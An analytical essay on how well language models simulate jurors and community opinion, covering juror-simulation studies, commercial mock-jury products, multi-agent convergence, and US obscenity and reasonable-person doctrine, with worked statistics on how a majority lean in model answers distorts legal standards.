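Harrington and Stillwell's tables give little support to their warning of larger errors for marginalised groups. Claude was closer to the truth for Hispanic jurors (1.96 points too low) than for white ones (2.36). Gemini's error was larger for Hispanic jurors (1.21 points) than for white ones (0.73), but with 113 Hispanic participants, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.4. In the text, they also mention a gap of 2.3 points between Gemini's white and Black jurors, but this can't be right, because in the table the errors for the two groups are within 0.1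 points of each other and the real gap was only 0.7.

### A score that rewards uniform jurors

On average, a person's rating is 2.03 away from the human average. Harrington and Stillwell treat this figure as the natural variability of human jurors and conclude that even the best model falls short of it. But a simulator that gave every juror the average rating would also score 2.03, even though its jurors would never disagree.

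A faithful simulator would instead draw its ratings from the same spread as people's. Its rating and the real person's would then both vary around the average, so the typical gap between them would be larger. If the ratings roughly follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ,

average distance from the mean = σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

average distance between two people = 2σ/√π ≈ 1.13σ

If jurors' answers are normally distributed, the average distance between two randomly chosen jurors is √2 times the average distance of a juror from the mean. An average distance of 2.03 from the mean implies a standard deviation of about 2.5, which fits those in the article. A simulator that faithfully reproduced the spread of jurors' answers would therefore score 2.87. A second sample of real jurors, used to predict the first, would have done worse than GPT-4.1 and barely better than Gemini.

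Ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 can't be exactly normally distributed. If they were spread evenly over a range, the ratio would be 1.33 and the faithful simulator would score 2.71, still worse than GPT-4.1's score. The same flaw makes modal collapse look good when researchers count matches with individuals.

To correct it, we can subtract half the average gap between two simulated jurors and half the average gap between two real ones:

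corrected error = E|X − Y| − ½E|X − X′| − ½E|Y − Y′|

X and X′ are simulated ratings, Y and Y′ are real ones, and E stands for the average. The quantity is never negative, and it is zero only when the simulated and real distributions are identical. Statisticians call twice this quantity the energy distance.

| Simulator | Mean absolute error | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the human average | 2.03 | 0.60 |
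| Draws from the human spread | 2.87 | 0 |

We can also use the formula to limit how much GPT-4.1's jurors could have disagreed, even though their standard deviations are missing. The corrected error can't be negative, so the average gap between two of its jurors who read the same version is at most 2 × 2.52 − 2.87 = 2.17 points. The average gap between two people is 2.87, so GPT-4.1's jurors disagreed at most about three quarters as much as real ones. This assumes that the demographic facts did little to help the model match individuals. That seems safe, because people within each of the larger demographic groups were nearly as far from their group's average as the whole sample was from the overall average.

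Harrington and Stillwell's attempt to build a better simulator has the same problem. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on their survey, pairing each question with its "mean or modal human answer". They report large improvements, including an average error of 0.31 points. A model given five demographic facts about a person can't come that close to individual ratings when people who share those facts differ so much. Either 0.31 measures the distance from group averages, or the model was repeating answers it had seen in training. Harrington and Stillwell had no separate set of jurors to test it on, though they plan to collect more than 5,000 responses and set some aside. But more data won't restore the disagreement if they keep training the model to give a single typical answer.

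### A narrow spread and a conviction threshold

In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) measured the spread of judgments directly. They repeated an experiment by Fraser and colleagues (2023), in which the jurors were 752 university students, according to *Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?*. The students read a trial transcript about an alleged sexual assault, estimated the probability that the defendant was guilty, and gave a verdict.

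The transcript had 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race (Black or white), his job (dentist or landscaper), the number of accusers (one or five) and the years that passed before the report to the police (5, 20 or 35). Sun and colleagues gave each version to each of three models 32 times, for 2,304 responses in total. The table shows each model's conviction rate, as implied by the article's regression results. Together, these rates give the 21% that the article reports for all three models.

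| | Average probability of guilt | Standard deviation | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 58.8% | 22 to 32 points | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 61.8% | 9.6 points | about 36% |
| o1 | 66.6% | 11.8 points | about 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 2.7 points | about 0.5% |

The models' answers varied less than the students', and the real difference is larger than these figures suggest. Each standard deviation for the students covers only people who read the same version, while the models' figures combine all 24 versions and so include variation caused by differences in the facts of the case.

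The models rated guilt as slightly more probable than the students did but convicted much less often. Sun and colleagues infer that the models applied a stricter standard of proof, and some responses did explain that a not guilty verdict doesn't mean the defendant is innocent. Such a standard affects verdicts far more when estimates vary as little as the models' did. Claude's estimates stayed close to 62%, evidently below its threshold for conviction, so it convicted only about four times in 768. The students' estimates ranged widely on both sides of whatever threshold they used, and about half of them convicted.

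A majority lean can't explain this result. With b = 3, it would lower a 49% conviction rate only to 47%, not to 21% or 0.5%. A lawyer who assembled 12 jurors from Claude's answers would get a unanimous first vote to acquit about 94% of the time, in a case that split the students almost evenly.

The experiment has two limits as a test of simulated panels. Sun and colleagues gave the models no personas, so the jurors differed only in the version of the case they received and the randomness of the output. Varied biographies might have produced more disagreement. They also ran Claude at a temperature of 0.5 and GPT-4o at 1.0, which may explain part of the difference between the two models.

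Sun and colleagues suggest that the uniformity of simulated jurors could be an advantage in court, because real verdicts depend partly on who happens to be on the jury. That is an argument for replacing jurors, but a lawyer who wants to predict what real jurors will do needs simulated ones whose verdicts vary as much as theirs.

### How changes to a case affect the verdict

Trial lawyers often want to compare two ways of presenting a case. A simulation with the wrong conviction rate could still help them do this if changing the presentation affected its verdicts the way it affects human jurors' verdicts.

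In the sexual assault experiment, some facts of the case shifted the models' verdicts in the same direction as the students'. The models' odds of convicting were 18 times higher with five accusers than with one, and the students also convicted more often when there were five. The models' odds were 1.6 times higher for a white defendant than for a Black one, the same direction Fraser and colleagues had found. But the models' odds were also 1.6 times higher after a delay of 5 years than after 35, while the delay had no robust effect on the students. The models were slightly harsher on the dentist than on the landscaper, a difference that was not robust among the students.

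Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, studied whether defence lawyers should have the defendant speak to the jury. The benchmark, JuryBench, has 500 contested criminal cases that GPT-5.4 wrote and a practising lawyer reviewed. Twenty models judged the cases in the roles of 12 jurors, who ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. They judged each case with and without a statement in which the defendant gave reasons for the act, expressed remorse or did both. The jurors either chose from a list of charges, which an expert had scored for severity from 0 to 15, or found the defendant not guilty.

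Twelve Americans without legal training judged 25 of the cases. The statement made their verdicts 0.29 points harsher on average and left 70% of them unchanged. On the same cases, 16 of the 20 models also became harsher. But the average effect ranged from 0.92 points harsher for Qwen3 to 0.50 points milder for Gemini 3 Flash, so a lawyer could get opposite advice depending on the model.

This comparison covers only the average change and how often verdicts changed, not how much jurors disagreed. Wu reports that the most common verdict in a case received 64.5% of simulated decisions on average, and that only three cases were unanimous. But those decisions come from 20 models. If each model always returned the same verdict in a given case, and 13 of the 20 models agreed, the share would be 65% even though no model's jury had a dissenter. The benchmark also has no human figure to compare with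 the 64.5%.

Conservative jurors in the simulation chose more severe charges than liberal ones. Wu cites studies of real jurors that found a difference in the same direction. But JuryBench can't show whether the models exaggerate the difference, because nearly all 12 human participants placed themselves near the political centre. The prompt also told the models that a juror's background might affect the decision, which could encourage stereotyped verdicts.

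### When model jurors confer

In all these experiments, jurors decide alone, but in October 2025 the University of North Carolina had ChatGPT, Claude and Grok discuss a case as a jury. Law students acted as lawyers and witnesses, and the models received the proceedings as text, according to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025). The fictional defendant was a Black 17-year-old who had stood behind a younger white student while someone else demanded the student's money. The jury had to decide whether he had taken part in the robbery or merely been there.

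ChatGPT initially favoured conviction, Claude favoured acquittal and Grok was undecided. After several rounds of discussion, ChatGPT changed its position, saying the evidence of shared intent was ambiguous, and all three voted to acquit.

Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed the trial, based it on a case in which he had represented the defendant. The judge in that case convicted, and an appeal court upheld the decision. This doesn't show that a human jury would have convicted, though Kennedy thinks some would. Nordstrom, in *The future of automated justice*, points out that human juries often reach different verdicts on the same facts, so we learn little by comparing one simulated verdict with one human verdict. ChatGPT's changed vote resembles the advantage that groups favouring acquittal have in mock juries, but one vote is too little to establish a pattern.

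The content of the discussion may be more informative. *From Brainstorming to Juror?* notes that the models seemingly ignored whether the defendant knew the others involved, which might have helped them infer his intentions. Eisha Jain, another law professor on the panel after the trial, said that real jurors draw on their own lives, such as how they made decisions at 15, and that the models' discussion included nothing like that.

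In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) ran many simulations of how copies of one model come to agree. In each round of their game, two copies chosen at random from a group each pick one of two words. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each copy's prompt includes a record of its last five encounters. The game ends when the whole group uses the same word or time runs out.

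The researchers tried 11 pairs of words with four models. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single copies already had, or create one where they had none. A single copy of Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger groups were more predictable, and above a certain size every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two for one of Llama's word pairs and around 10,000 for one of Qwen's. In a smaller test, the copies also exchanged short reasons for their choices, and preferences still grew stronger with group size.

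These groups had no evidence to weigh and earned points only for agreeing, whereas a juror who remains unpersuaded should hold out. But a unanimity rule also pressures jurors to agree. If model juries behave like these groups, 12 copies of a model could reach a verdict that a single copy would not favour, and the first ballot would predict the outcome less reliably than it does for human juries. Running the same jury again might also produce the same verdict nearly every time, and a lawyer could easily mistake that consistency for evidence of a strong case.

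### Simulated juries on sale

Wu reports that some lawyers already rehearse trials with jurors simulated by language models. Viewpoints, one of the companies selling this service, lets lawyers upload exhibits, choose a panel whose demographics match the place of the trial, and question its members, with results in minutes. The company says that mock trials with real people typically cost $40,000 to $100,000 and take months to organise. It also says that "outlier opinions" could skew the results of their small panels, but a lawyer preparing for a real jury needs to hear from people with such opinions because they are the potential dissenters.

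Harrington and Stillwell name several other companies in this market and criticise the lack of public evidence that such tools work. Their main example, JuryLab, infers reactions from people's faces as they watch trial videos. They say its system has no published accuracy figures and no comparison with representative jurors.

Schweitzer and Salerno (2025) tested commercially available AI mock jurors on two cases. The law firm Holland & Hart quotes their conclusion that the predictions differed widely from human decisions and "differ among each other and even within themselves", but doesn't give the figures behind it. Predictions can be inconsistent even when the simulated jurors are alike, as with the correlated juries in the previous section.

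Models correctly predicted some average effects in the experiments above, so the Holland & Hart commentary goes too far in arguing that they have nothing to draw on for a new case because nobody has yet written about how jurors will react to it. The commentary also recommends the judgment of experienced jury consultants, which may not be a strong standard. In *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026), two conventional statistical classifiers significantly outperformed professional consultants who had the same information about jurors. Those classifiers were trained on questionnaires from human mock jurors, unlike a general-purpose chat model with a persona prompt.

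Viewpoints has published one comparison of its AI jurors with people, in For The Defense, a magazine for defence lawyers. A human mock jury in one injury case voted 7 to 4 for the defendant after deliberating, and the company put the same case to 100 AI jurors. Eleven independent votes would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, and these votes weren't independent because the jurors had talked to one another. Whether a simulated panel came close to this jury's split or far from it, the result would show little about how accurate the product is.

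After the vote, a moderator spent an hour asking the human jurors for their reasons. Some had wanted to see surveillance video from the bar, and some doubted that a man in the case had been drunk. Users of the simulation could also ask its jurors for reasons, but a model's stated reason may have little to do with its answer. In six responses to George's confession, Claude justified a rating of 2 by citing the juror's education, for instance "as someone with higher education". But when the accomplice had no name, it gave ratings of about 2 at every level of education. A lawyer who read only those six explanations would have tried to select jurors by education without good reason.

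## Whether a community standard is a majority opinion

A community standard makes a legal judgment, such as what is obscene, depend on the views of a community. This gives a court a less definite target than lawyers have when they simulate a jury to predict what particular people will decide. If the standard is simply what most people think, a model that leans toward majority opinion will still give the correct answer, as long as it identifies the larger side correctly. But if the standard also depends on how many people disagree, or on which community they live in, that lean could lead a court to the wrong answer.

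### The American obscenity test

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, but in *Roth v. United States* (1957) the Supreme Court held that it doesn't protect obscenity. American courts had long followed *Regina v. Hicklin*, an English case of 1868. It held that a work was obscene if it tended to corrupt the people most open to corruption, and a single passage could be enough to make a whole book obscene. *Roth* replaced those people with "the average person, applying contemporary community standards", and required jurors to judge the work as a whole. The trial judge in *Roth* had told jurors to consider everyone in the community, including the educated and the uneducated, the religious and the irreligious. Alan Miller points out in *The Problem of Obscenity* (2024) that the Court approved this instruction but has never explained how to derive a single standard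 from all those people's views.

The current test for obscenity comes from the Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973), a case about explicit advertising brochures sent by post. A work is obscene only if it meets three conditions. First, the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest, meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex. Second, it depicts sexual conduct that state law defines, and does so in a patently offensive way. Third, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

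Community standards govern the first two conditions, which the Supreme Court called essentially factual questions for the jury, but not the third, which concerns the work's value. Alan Miller summarises *Pope v. Illinois* (1987) as holding that jurors must judge value as a reasonable person would, and that a work's value doesn't vary with how much local acceptance it has won.

In *Miller v. California*, the Supreme Court ruled that the jury could apply California's community standards instead of a national standard. According to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia of the First Amendment, courts have since accepted communities ranging from a whole state to a three-county region. This gives prosecutors some choice of where to bring a case. Federal agents once bought films online in Pittsburgh so that the government could prosecute the films' Los Angeles producer in western Pennsylvania.

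### Neither a poll nor a free choice

Jurors normally judge a community's standards from their own knowledge of the community, without any evidence of what its members think. *Hamling v. United States* (1974) let them apply local standards even in a federal prosecution for mailing obscene material. Iowa had chosen not to regulate the distribution of obscene material to adults, but *Smith v. United States* (1977) held that a federal jury could still find that such material offended community standards there. The Supreme Court reasoned that a legislature can no more declare what those standards are than it can define "reasonableness".

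But it matters who belongs to the community. In *Pinkus v. United States* (1978), the trial judge had told the jury to include children and sensitive people in it. The Supreme Court excluded children, reasoning that a jury that counted them might reach "a much lower 'average'". It kept sensitive adults because they are part of the community too.

The word "average" could mean several things. A federal court in Florida described the standard in 1990 as an "aggregation or average of everyone's attitudes", and one commentator has proposed a mathematical average or a median. Suppose that, on a tolerance scale from 0 to 10, 70% of adults score 8 and 30% score 2. The median is 8 and the average is 6.2. In a simulation with b = 3 in the sharpening formula, 93% of adults score 8, so the average rises to 7.6 while the median stays at 8. A majority lean is therefore misleading only if the standard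 is the average, which, unlike the median, depends on how large the minority is and how strongly it objects.

Verdicts don't reveal which version of the standard jurors use. In *Postmodern Community Standards*, a review of Kendra Albert's essay on this history, Grimmelmann explains that a jury's verdict settles whether a work offended the standard without stating what the standard was. Lawyers quoted in the encyclopedia say that two juries have disagreed about the same film, weeks apart, in the same courthouse and before the same judge. Courts have also made very little new obscenity law since the mid-2000s. Researchers would therefore have almost nothing official to check a model's account of a community standard against.

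### Alan Miller's theorem

A median or an average also requires a single scale of tolerance, and there may not be one. One person may accept violent sexual images but not blasphemous ones, and another the reverse. Alan Miller therefore treats a person's standard instead as a list of all the possible works that person considers obscene. He assumes that the community's list depends only on its members' lists, and that no list, whether a person's or the community's, may include every work, because freedom of speech would then mean nothing. He proposes four axioms for any rule that combines the lists.

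| Axiom | What it requires | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity | If everyone has the same standard, it is the community's standard | Nothing is ever obscene |
| Responsiveness | If people change their standards and nobody becomes less tolerant, the community doesn't either | Majority rule, but with unanimity instead whenever a majority would ban everything |
| Anonymity | If two people swap standards, the community's standard stays the same | Majority rule, except that the president can clear any work |
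| Neutrality | If everyone swaps their judgments of two works, the community does too | Majority rule, except that the Bible is never obscene |

Miller proves that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms: a work is obscene only if every member of the community considers it obscene. This rule is useless to a prosecutor, because a single resident who disagrees, who may well be the defendant, would be enough to clear any work.

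We can reject ordinary majority rule before applying the axioms. Imagine three residents, one of whom tolerates only films, one only books and one only pictures, and suppose these categories are equally large and cover all works. Two of the three residents object to every work, so majority rule bans everything. We could instead require unanimity to ban a work whenever a majority would ban everything, which would make all three categories lawful. But suppose the resident who likes films comes to tolerate books as well. Books now have a majority, so majority rule applies again and films become obscene, even though one resident has become more tolerant and nobody has become less so.

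The first of the proof's two steps concerns a work that everyone considers obscene. If all the members widened their standards until each tolerated everything that anyone had tolerated before, they would share one standard. By homogeneity, that standard would be the community's, and it would still exclude the work. Going back to the original standards makes people less tolerant, so by responsiveness the community can't begin to tolerate the work.

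The next case is a work that at least one person tolerates. We can narrow everyone's standard until no two people tolerate the same work and everyone tolerates the same amount, with one person still tolerating this work, as in the example of the three residents. People and works are now interchangeable, so anonymity and neutrality require the community to tolerate either every work that someone tolerates or none of them. Tolerating none would ban everything, so the community must tolerate them all. Restoring the original standards makes people more tolerant, so by responsiveness the work remains lawful.

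A defender of community standards has to give up at least one condition. Homogeneity is hard to reject, since it would be strange to overrule a community that agreed about everything. A court could drop anonymity, for example by giving parents' views extra weight, but it would then need a reason to give everyone else's less.

The assumption that a community can't ban everything looks easier to give up than any of the axioms. The rest of the *Miller v. California* test protects works that have serious value or don't depict sexual conduct. If community standards apply only to the remaining works, a majority could condemn all of those without banning most books and films. Alan Miller replies that people's standards cover all works, and that "obscene" means much worse than average, which can't be true of every work. But all the works left unprotected could be much worse than the average of all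 works, so his reply doesn't seem to rescue the assumption. Without it, majority rule satisfies all four axioms. But so do rules that require 60% or 90% of people to object before a work is banned, so the axioms no longer give a reason to prefer a bare majority.

Another way out is to assume that people disagree in fewer ways than the theorem allows. If we return to the single scale, so that everyone ranks works in the same order from mild to extreme and differs only over where to draw the line, majority rule always leaves something lawful, namely whatever the median person tolerates.

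### The reasonable person

The value condition in the obscenity test depends on a reasonable person, and so do large parts of the law on accidents, contracts and advertising. Legal scholars disagree about who this person is. Some take a statistical view, in which reasonable conduct is what people ordinarily do, as when an English court in 1837 spoke of "a man of ordinary prudence". Others take a normative view, in which reasonable conduct is what people ought to do. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1932, for example, that some precautions are so imperative that even their universal neglect is no excuse. A third group combines the two views, including Kevin Tobia (2018), who calls reasonableness "partly statistical and partly prescriptive".

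Suppose 80% of a town's cyclists ride at night without lights, and one of them hits a pedestrian. On the statistical view the cyclist acted reasonably, and on the normative view common practice is irrelevant, so a majority lean changes neither verdict. On the mixed view, common practice counts in the cyclist's favour without settling the case, so its frequency matters. A majority lean with b = 3 would make the 20% of cyclists who use lights appear to be only 1.5%, and a common precaution would look rare.

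Yonathan Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, argues that this debate has lasted so long partly because nobody could cheaply find out what ordinary people think. In *Leonard v. PepsiCo*, a judge had to decide alone whether a television advertisement showing a fighter jet among the prizes for collecting Pepsi points was a serious offer. She concluded that no reasonable person would have thought so. Arbel proposes that judges in her position consult language models.

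To test the idea, Arbel repeated three published studies with seven or eight models from 2025, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This produced nearly 10,000 simulated decisions, each from a separate session with no memory of the others. In the first two studies, Arbel assigned different versions of a story at random, so a model couldn't compare the versions and guess what the researcher wanted.

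In the first study, on negligence, people read about accidents that someone could have prevented by taking a precaution. They judged that person more harshly when 90% of others took the precaution than when 10% did. Whether the precaution was worth its cost made little difference, although legal textbooks emphasise cost. In the second study, a shop assistant lied to a customer who wanted reward points and planned to give the product away. The lie was either about what the product was or about whether it earned points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they thought he had consented more fully when he was told that lie.

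| | People | Models with personas |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence: effect of the precaution being common (21-point scale) | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| Negligence: effect of the precaution being worth its cost | 1.11 (could be chance) | 4.41 |
| Consent after a lie about the product (1 to 7) | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Consent after a lie about the points | 4.72 | 2.42 |

In the third study, a company promised a consumer that there would be no fees and then charged $2.99 per payment under a clause in the fine print. People thought a court would probably enforce the fee, were less sure that the consumer had consented to it, and considered it unfair. All eight models ranked the three judgments in the same order.

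Arbel argues that these patterns are good evidence because they contradict legal doctrine. A model repeating textbooks would have put cost first in the negligence cases and treated the more important lie as more damaging to consent. The models seem instead to have learned how ordinary people judge.

If so, a judge could check the intuition that no reasonable person would hold a particular view before ruling on that basis. A tenant in a dispute over repairs could try an argument on simulated people instead of paying for a mock jury. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, could get a first impression of how consumers understand "Made in the USA". When it reviewed its rules in 2020, it relied on a 25-year-old survey. Arbel wants courts to treat the results as an aid to judgment, disclose the model and the prompts, and let the other side try different ones. Arbel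 thinks the models' "majoritarian bent" suits them to the reasonable person standard, but warns that it may marginalise minorities.

### What the replications leave open

The studies appeared in law reviews in 2020 and 2021, so they may be in the models' training data. Separate sessions keep a model from comparing two versions of a story, but its answers could still draw on an article that reports how people responded to both. Answers that contradict the textbooks could also come from the articles, which report the same patterns. Arbel concedes that some leakage is possible. New stories would be a better test, if researchers gave them to the models before anyone published the human results.

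The third study is also weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents from Harvard and Yale law schools had answered the same questions and ranked the three judgments in the same order as everyone else, so the models' ranking can't show whether they judge like consumers or like lawyers. Five of the eight models gave scores closer to the consumers', but that could easily happen by chance.

The bigger problem is that Arbel mainly tests whether a change in the story moves the average judgment in the right direction. On a yes-or-no question, a majority lean can't make a simulation fail that test, because in the sharpening formula the simulated share rises whenever the real share rises, whatever the value of b. If a new fact raises the share of people who find a driver negligent from 55% to 60%, a simulation with b = 3 shows a rise from 65% to 77%. The direction is right, but the simulation has lost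 much of the disagreement.

Many legal questions also depend on the level of opinion. After the lie about points, people's average rating of consent was 4.72, on the "consented" side of the midpoint of 4, while the models' average was 2.42. A judge could learn from the models which lie people consider worse for consent, but would probably get the wrong answer about whether people think this customer consented. Arbel accepts that models are better at identifying what matters than how much it matters. That supports using them to compare two product labels, but not to decide whether one label is misleading.

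The Pepsi case is even harder for a model with a majority lean. The judge concluded that *no* reasonable person would take the offer seriously, so the people who matter most are the minority who might. Suppose 20% of teenagers thought the jet was really on offer. In a simulation with b = 3, only 1.5% would think so. The judge would take that result as confirmation, although a fair sample would have given her a reason to hesitate.

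### Chatbots and the ordinary meaning of words

Some judges have already consulted chatbots, though about the meaning of words rather than standards of conduct. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), a federal appeals court considered whether a man who installed an in-ground trampoline was doing "landscaping" under his insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result and suggested in a separate opinion that judges looking for the ordinary meaning of a legal text might consult language models, since these learn from everyday writing and anyone can use them. In *United States v. Deleon*, the question was whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" him. Newsom repeatedly asked three models what the phrase meant. Their definitions consistently required tangible force, which matched the dictionaries and his own view.

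That consistency does not show how widely a definition is shared, because a model that strongly favors the majority view will give the same definition every time whether 60% of English speakers share it or 95% do. The difference could matter to a judge, because a phrase that divides ordinary readers may not have one ordinary meaning. Asking the model what share of speakers would call the trampoline landscaping would be more useful, since models estimate a division of opinion better than they simulate it. For the textbook rule "no vehicles in the park", Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams similarly had a GPT model estimate how many participants in an earlier survey would have called a bicycle, an ambulance and other objects vehicles.

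In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) object to the whole approach. They point out that Engel and McAdams tried several prompts and kept one that reproduced the survey, so the model recovered an answer that was already known. This objection would be much weaker if the same prompt also predicted surveys about other words. Pruss and Allen also expect judges to choose models and prompts that give a convenient answer, as critics say some judges already do with dictionaries.

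Their main argument would apply even to a perfect model. Judges who rely on ordinary meaning look for what the words convey to reasonable people, as Antonin Scalia, the Supreme Court justice most closely associated with the method, defined it. That can differ from what any actual group of people thinks, because someone has to decide who is reasonable and how much context they know. Those are value judgments, which can't be settled with a survey. A judge who deferred to a survey on whether the cashier was restrained would be giving its respondents a job that the Constitution gives to courts.

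This argument is convincing against letting a model decide a case, which Newsom also rejects, but less so against using a model as evidence. Pruss and Allen expect judges to treat models as one more flawed source, like dictionaries, and a judge who has to imagine a reasonable reader may as well know how actual readers divide. But the judge would need to know how evenly they divide, and a model's lean toward the majority hides this.

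### One county, three readings

Suppose a prosecutor brings an obscenity case in a county where 55% of adults tolerate the work, compared with 40% nationally. The defence lawyer asks a model to simulate the county's adults.

Under a majority reading of the standard, a work is acceptable if more than half the community tolerates it. A tolerance reading is more permissive, and a work offends the community only if nearly everyone rejects it. For example, a work might be acceptable if at least a quarter of adults tolerate it, although no court has set such a figure. Under a local reading, the county's opinion counts, not the nation's. This reading can be combined with either of the other two, so the table shows what happens when the model estimates the county's opinion correctly, when its estimate is halfway between the county's opinion and the nation's, and when it gives the national opinion.

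| Opinion the model starts from | Share who tolerate the work | Simulated share, b = 3 | Majority reading | Tolerance reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The county's | 55% | 65% | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Halfway to the nation's | 47.5% | 43% | Offensive | Acceptable |
| The nation's | 40% | 23% | Offensive | Offensive |

The correct local answer is "acceptable" under both readings. When the model knows the county, its lean exaggerates the margin but does no harm to the verdict. Under the majority reading, the wrong verdicts in the second and third rows come entirely from using the wrong community, since 47.5% and 40% are already minorities. Under the tolerance reading, the third row needs both errors. National opinion alone, at 40%, would have cleared the work, and so would the lean alone. (The dissenters in *Miller v. California* wanted a national standard. On their view the third row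 describes the right community, and its majority verdict is correct.)

The lean alone can produce the wrong result for a less popular work. If 30% of the county's adults tolerate the work, it passes the tolerance reading. With b = 3, only 7% of simulated adults tolerate it, so it fails, even though the model simulates the right county and gets the majority opinion right.

Asking the model for percentages would avoid most of the sharpening but not the pull toward national opinion, and Arbel warns that simulations become less reliable as the group becomes more specific. A model's training data may include only a few thousand words about a county's tastes. Local evidence can also contradict a place's reputation. In 2003 a video store owner in Provo, Utah, a city known as conservative, persuaded a jury to acquit him of obscenity charges. According to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia,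 he did so with figures on how often local cable customers and hotel guests had paid to watch adult films.
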